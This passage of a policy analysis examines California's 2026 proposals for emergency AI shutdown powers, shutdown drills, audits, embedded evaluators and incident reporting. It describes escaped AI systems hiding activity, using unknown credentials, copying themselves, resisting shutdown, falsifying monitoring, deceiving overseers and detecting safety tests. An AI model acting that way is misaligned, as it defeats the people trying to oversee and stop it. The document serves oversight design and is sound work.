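A shutdown rule needs the same kind of test. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the bill's critics, and opponents objected to its "technically infeasible requirements", according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

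After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom reconsidered. On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a kill switch, place outside evaluators in AI companies, verify the companies' safety frameworks and make them report more incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order did not itself require any company to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

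The agencies' report recommends a legal power to stop a model. State officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds these details:

- The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.
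- The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

These were recommendations, which the legislature could take up when it returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals for emergency powers in California and Congress, none of them yet law. It warned that such powers are of little use unless people know what evidence should trigger them.

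In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a state official with full power to order a shutdown would not have known whose models to stop until OpenAI made the connection a week later. The power might have been more useful after that, while OpenAI was still finding versions of the research models to shut down.

### What has to be true for a switch to work

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six ways to respond to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, from the mildest to the most drastic:

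| Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
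| Force others to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies and data centre operators | They miss one connection, or the law is unclear |
| Cut its electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves abroad |

None of these can work unless somebody has the authority to act. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system in the United States today. If the companies involved refused, the government would probably have to go to court. The California proposal would fill part of this gap for one state.

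The action also has to reach every copy of the model. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a copy could run in many smaller and less visible places. Even if the building is known, cutting the power might not stop the copy, because backup supplies kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. According to the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

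How fast people need to act depends on how fast the system spreads. If a single copy starts spreading and the number of copies doubles every hour, people will have 16 copies to stop after four hours and 256 after eight. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Finally, services that depend on the system need a fallback. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, stopping the model could harm patients, and an official who knows this may wait too long to order it. The hospital should have another way to schedule operations that its staff have practised using.

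An unannounced drill could test all of this. A regulator could place a harmless agent on the company's systems and give it some credentials that the response team doesn't know about. The regulator would then record how long it took for staff to notice the agent, for somebody to decide to act and for the last copy to stop, using independent network records to confirm when the last copy stopped. Customers would switch to their fallbacks and count the tasks they couldn't complete. To test authority, officials could send a mock order to the company and its cloud provider and see whether anyone acts on it.

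According to Al Bayan, the California report recommends regular, independent tests of shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. This partly addresses a complaint Colgan and colleagues made three weeks earlier, that proposals focused on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how to stop it.

But a drill with a harmless agent can't show how a hostile one would behave. A capable system might falsify the monitoring or deceive the people who would order the shutdown. A model may also recognise the drill. According to a news summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

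### Audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports

If a company runs its own drills, the public has to take its word for the results. California's SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the government checks their claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI assessors and auditors mentioned earlier.

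Outsiders can check a company in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access needed | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Usually the company | Models, logs and staff, for a limited time | Whether the company's claims hold up when someone else tests them |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, or a regulator funded by company fees | Continuous access to alerts and decisions | Warnings that staff dismissed between audits |
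| Incident report | The company pays to write it, the state to read it | The company's account, and preferably its logs | Late discoveries, and similar failures at several companies |

An auditor who relies on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The experts advising Newsom want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. They also suggest a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service, not the audits. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, which matters less if companies can't refuse them.

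The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes another way to pay for oversight, from a proposed California ballot initiative. Companies would pay registration fees and yearly charges to a state commission, so no single company could threaten to take its business elsewhere. The commission could certify evaluators, investigate companies and issue emergency orders.

Access matters as much as money. The California report proposes giving auditors "sufficient" access to models and having them send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. A law should define "sufficient" and let auditors choose which weeks of logs to read, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

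In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators from outside the companies (Social Europe, 2026). Such an evaluator at OpenAI could have asked why the test continued after the alert on 27 June, and told senior staff about the agents' message board. The evaluator would have needed permission to see the alerts, and someone outside the company to tell if staff ignored these concerns. In *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi calls OpenAI's new evaluators "somewhat embedded", which leaves unclear how much they are allowed to see.

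The advisers want to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan adds that companies would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. But a short deadline does not help while a company is unaware of the incident. After the Australian Medicare incident, a 48-hour rule that counted from discovery would have cut the reporting delay by 8 to 38 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that regulators can see which companies are slow to notice incidents.

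Some incidents will become known only if an employee reports them. The advisers would extend California's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

Testing to meet these requirements can be expensive. If an expert charges $100 to write each planted error, 100 errors cost $10,000 and 400 cost $40,000, but the larger test only makes the confidence interval about half as wide. A small company might not be able to afford this. A regulator could demand larger tests only where errors do serious harm, and let companies that use the same AI system share the cost of writing the planted errors.

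Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing an unfixed security fault helps attackers and publishing the planted errors ruins the next test. Governments can be secretive too. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores, the number of tests and the version of the system, and to keep faults confidential until the company has fixed them.

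Capture, in which a regulator or auditor starts serving the industry it should check, is harder to prevent. AI has few experts, and they move between the companies and the bodies that check them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of their co-authors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. One of their advisers has joined OpenAI. This doesn't show that any of them is biased. A regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would also struggle to judge a test.

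Regulators could make their staff wait before joining a company they had overseen, and rotate auditors between companies. They could also test the auditors by planting 20 known faults in a system and counting how many each auditor finds. If an auditor finds 12, the 95% interval for that auditor's detection rate is about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to rank good auditors but narrow enough to distinguish them from one who finds two.

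### Reporting results so that people believe the right thing

A company that fails a planted-error test can still truthfully advertise that humans oversee its AI. The law could require it to show the result next to any such claim, as a count that people can picture:

> In March, our clerks stopped 60 of 100 planted errors, fewer than the 70 the law requires. They also wrongly blocked 3 of every 100 correct payments. An outside tester chose the errors.

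A label with several levels could give the same information more briefly, if companies had to display low ratings too.

A poor score can mislead people who don't know the alternative. In the example with 10,000 payments, the clerks miss 80 errors and wrongly block 294 payments, so 374 payments go wrong. If clerks working without the agent would get 600 wrong, the company is still better off using the agent. The full results should include this comparison, along with the 200 payments the agent would get wrong by itself.

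The regulator can test whether the notice works by asking a random sample of customers how many of 100 errors they think the clerks would stop, after showing half of them the notice. If the clerks actually stop 60, and the average answer is 90 without the notice and 65 with it, the notice has reduced customers' overestimate from 30 errors to 5. If the answers hardly differ, the regulator needs to rewrite the notice. The regulator should also set a deadline for the company to improve, because correcting customers' beliefs doesn't prevent bad payments.

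People may also care who publishes the figures. Social Europe reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, conducted between 2024 and 2025, in which a majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The survey did not test whether people would believe such an authority's results.

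### Review dates

Lawmakers face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench a rule that doesn't work, and if they wait, people may be seriously harmed. A review date lets them act early and correct their mistakes. Before the rule starts, the law should say what the regulator will measure, how much improvement would justify the rule and what happens if it falls short. Kentucky's requirement for a person in heavy automated trucks had an end date but no such test.

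Suppose a law requires hospitals that use a diagnostic AI system to name an overseer, and lawmakers decide in advance that the rule is worth keeping only if it raises error detection by at least 10 percentage points. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, must comply a year before the others. During that year, testers plant 1,000 errors in each group, and staff catch 600 in the hospitals with a named overseer and 580 in the rest. If the results are independent, the difference of two percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 6 points. This rules out an improvement of 10 points, so lawmakers should repeal the rule or replace it with one that requires a specific result.

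For a rule against rare disasters, the review would have to rely on drills and near misses.

Reviews also need to repeat old tests, because AI systems change. An overseer who caught 75% of the old model's errors might catch only half of the new model's, because the new errors look more plausible.

The law must also say what happens if a review finds too little evidence either way. If the rule continues by default, it can stay in force for decades even if it is useless. If it expires by default, companies that dislike it have a reason to withhold data that might show it works. Lawmakers can remove that incentive by putting the duty to report test results in a separate law that doesn't expire with the rule.
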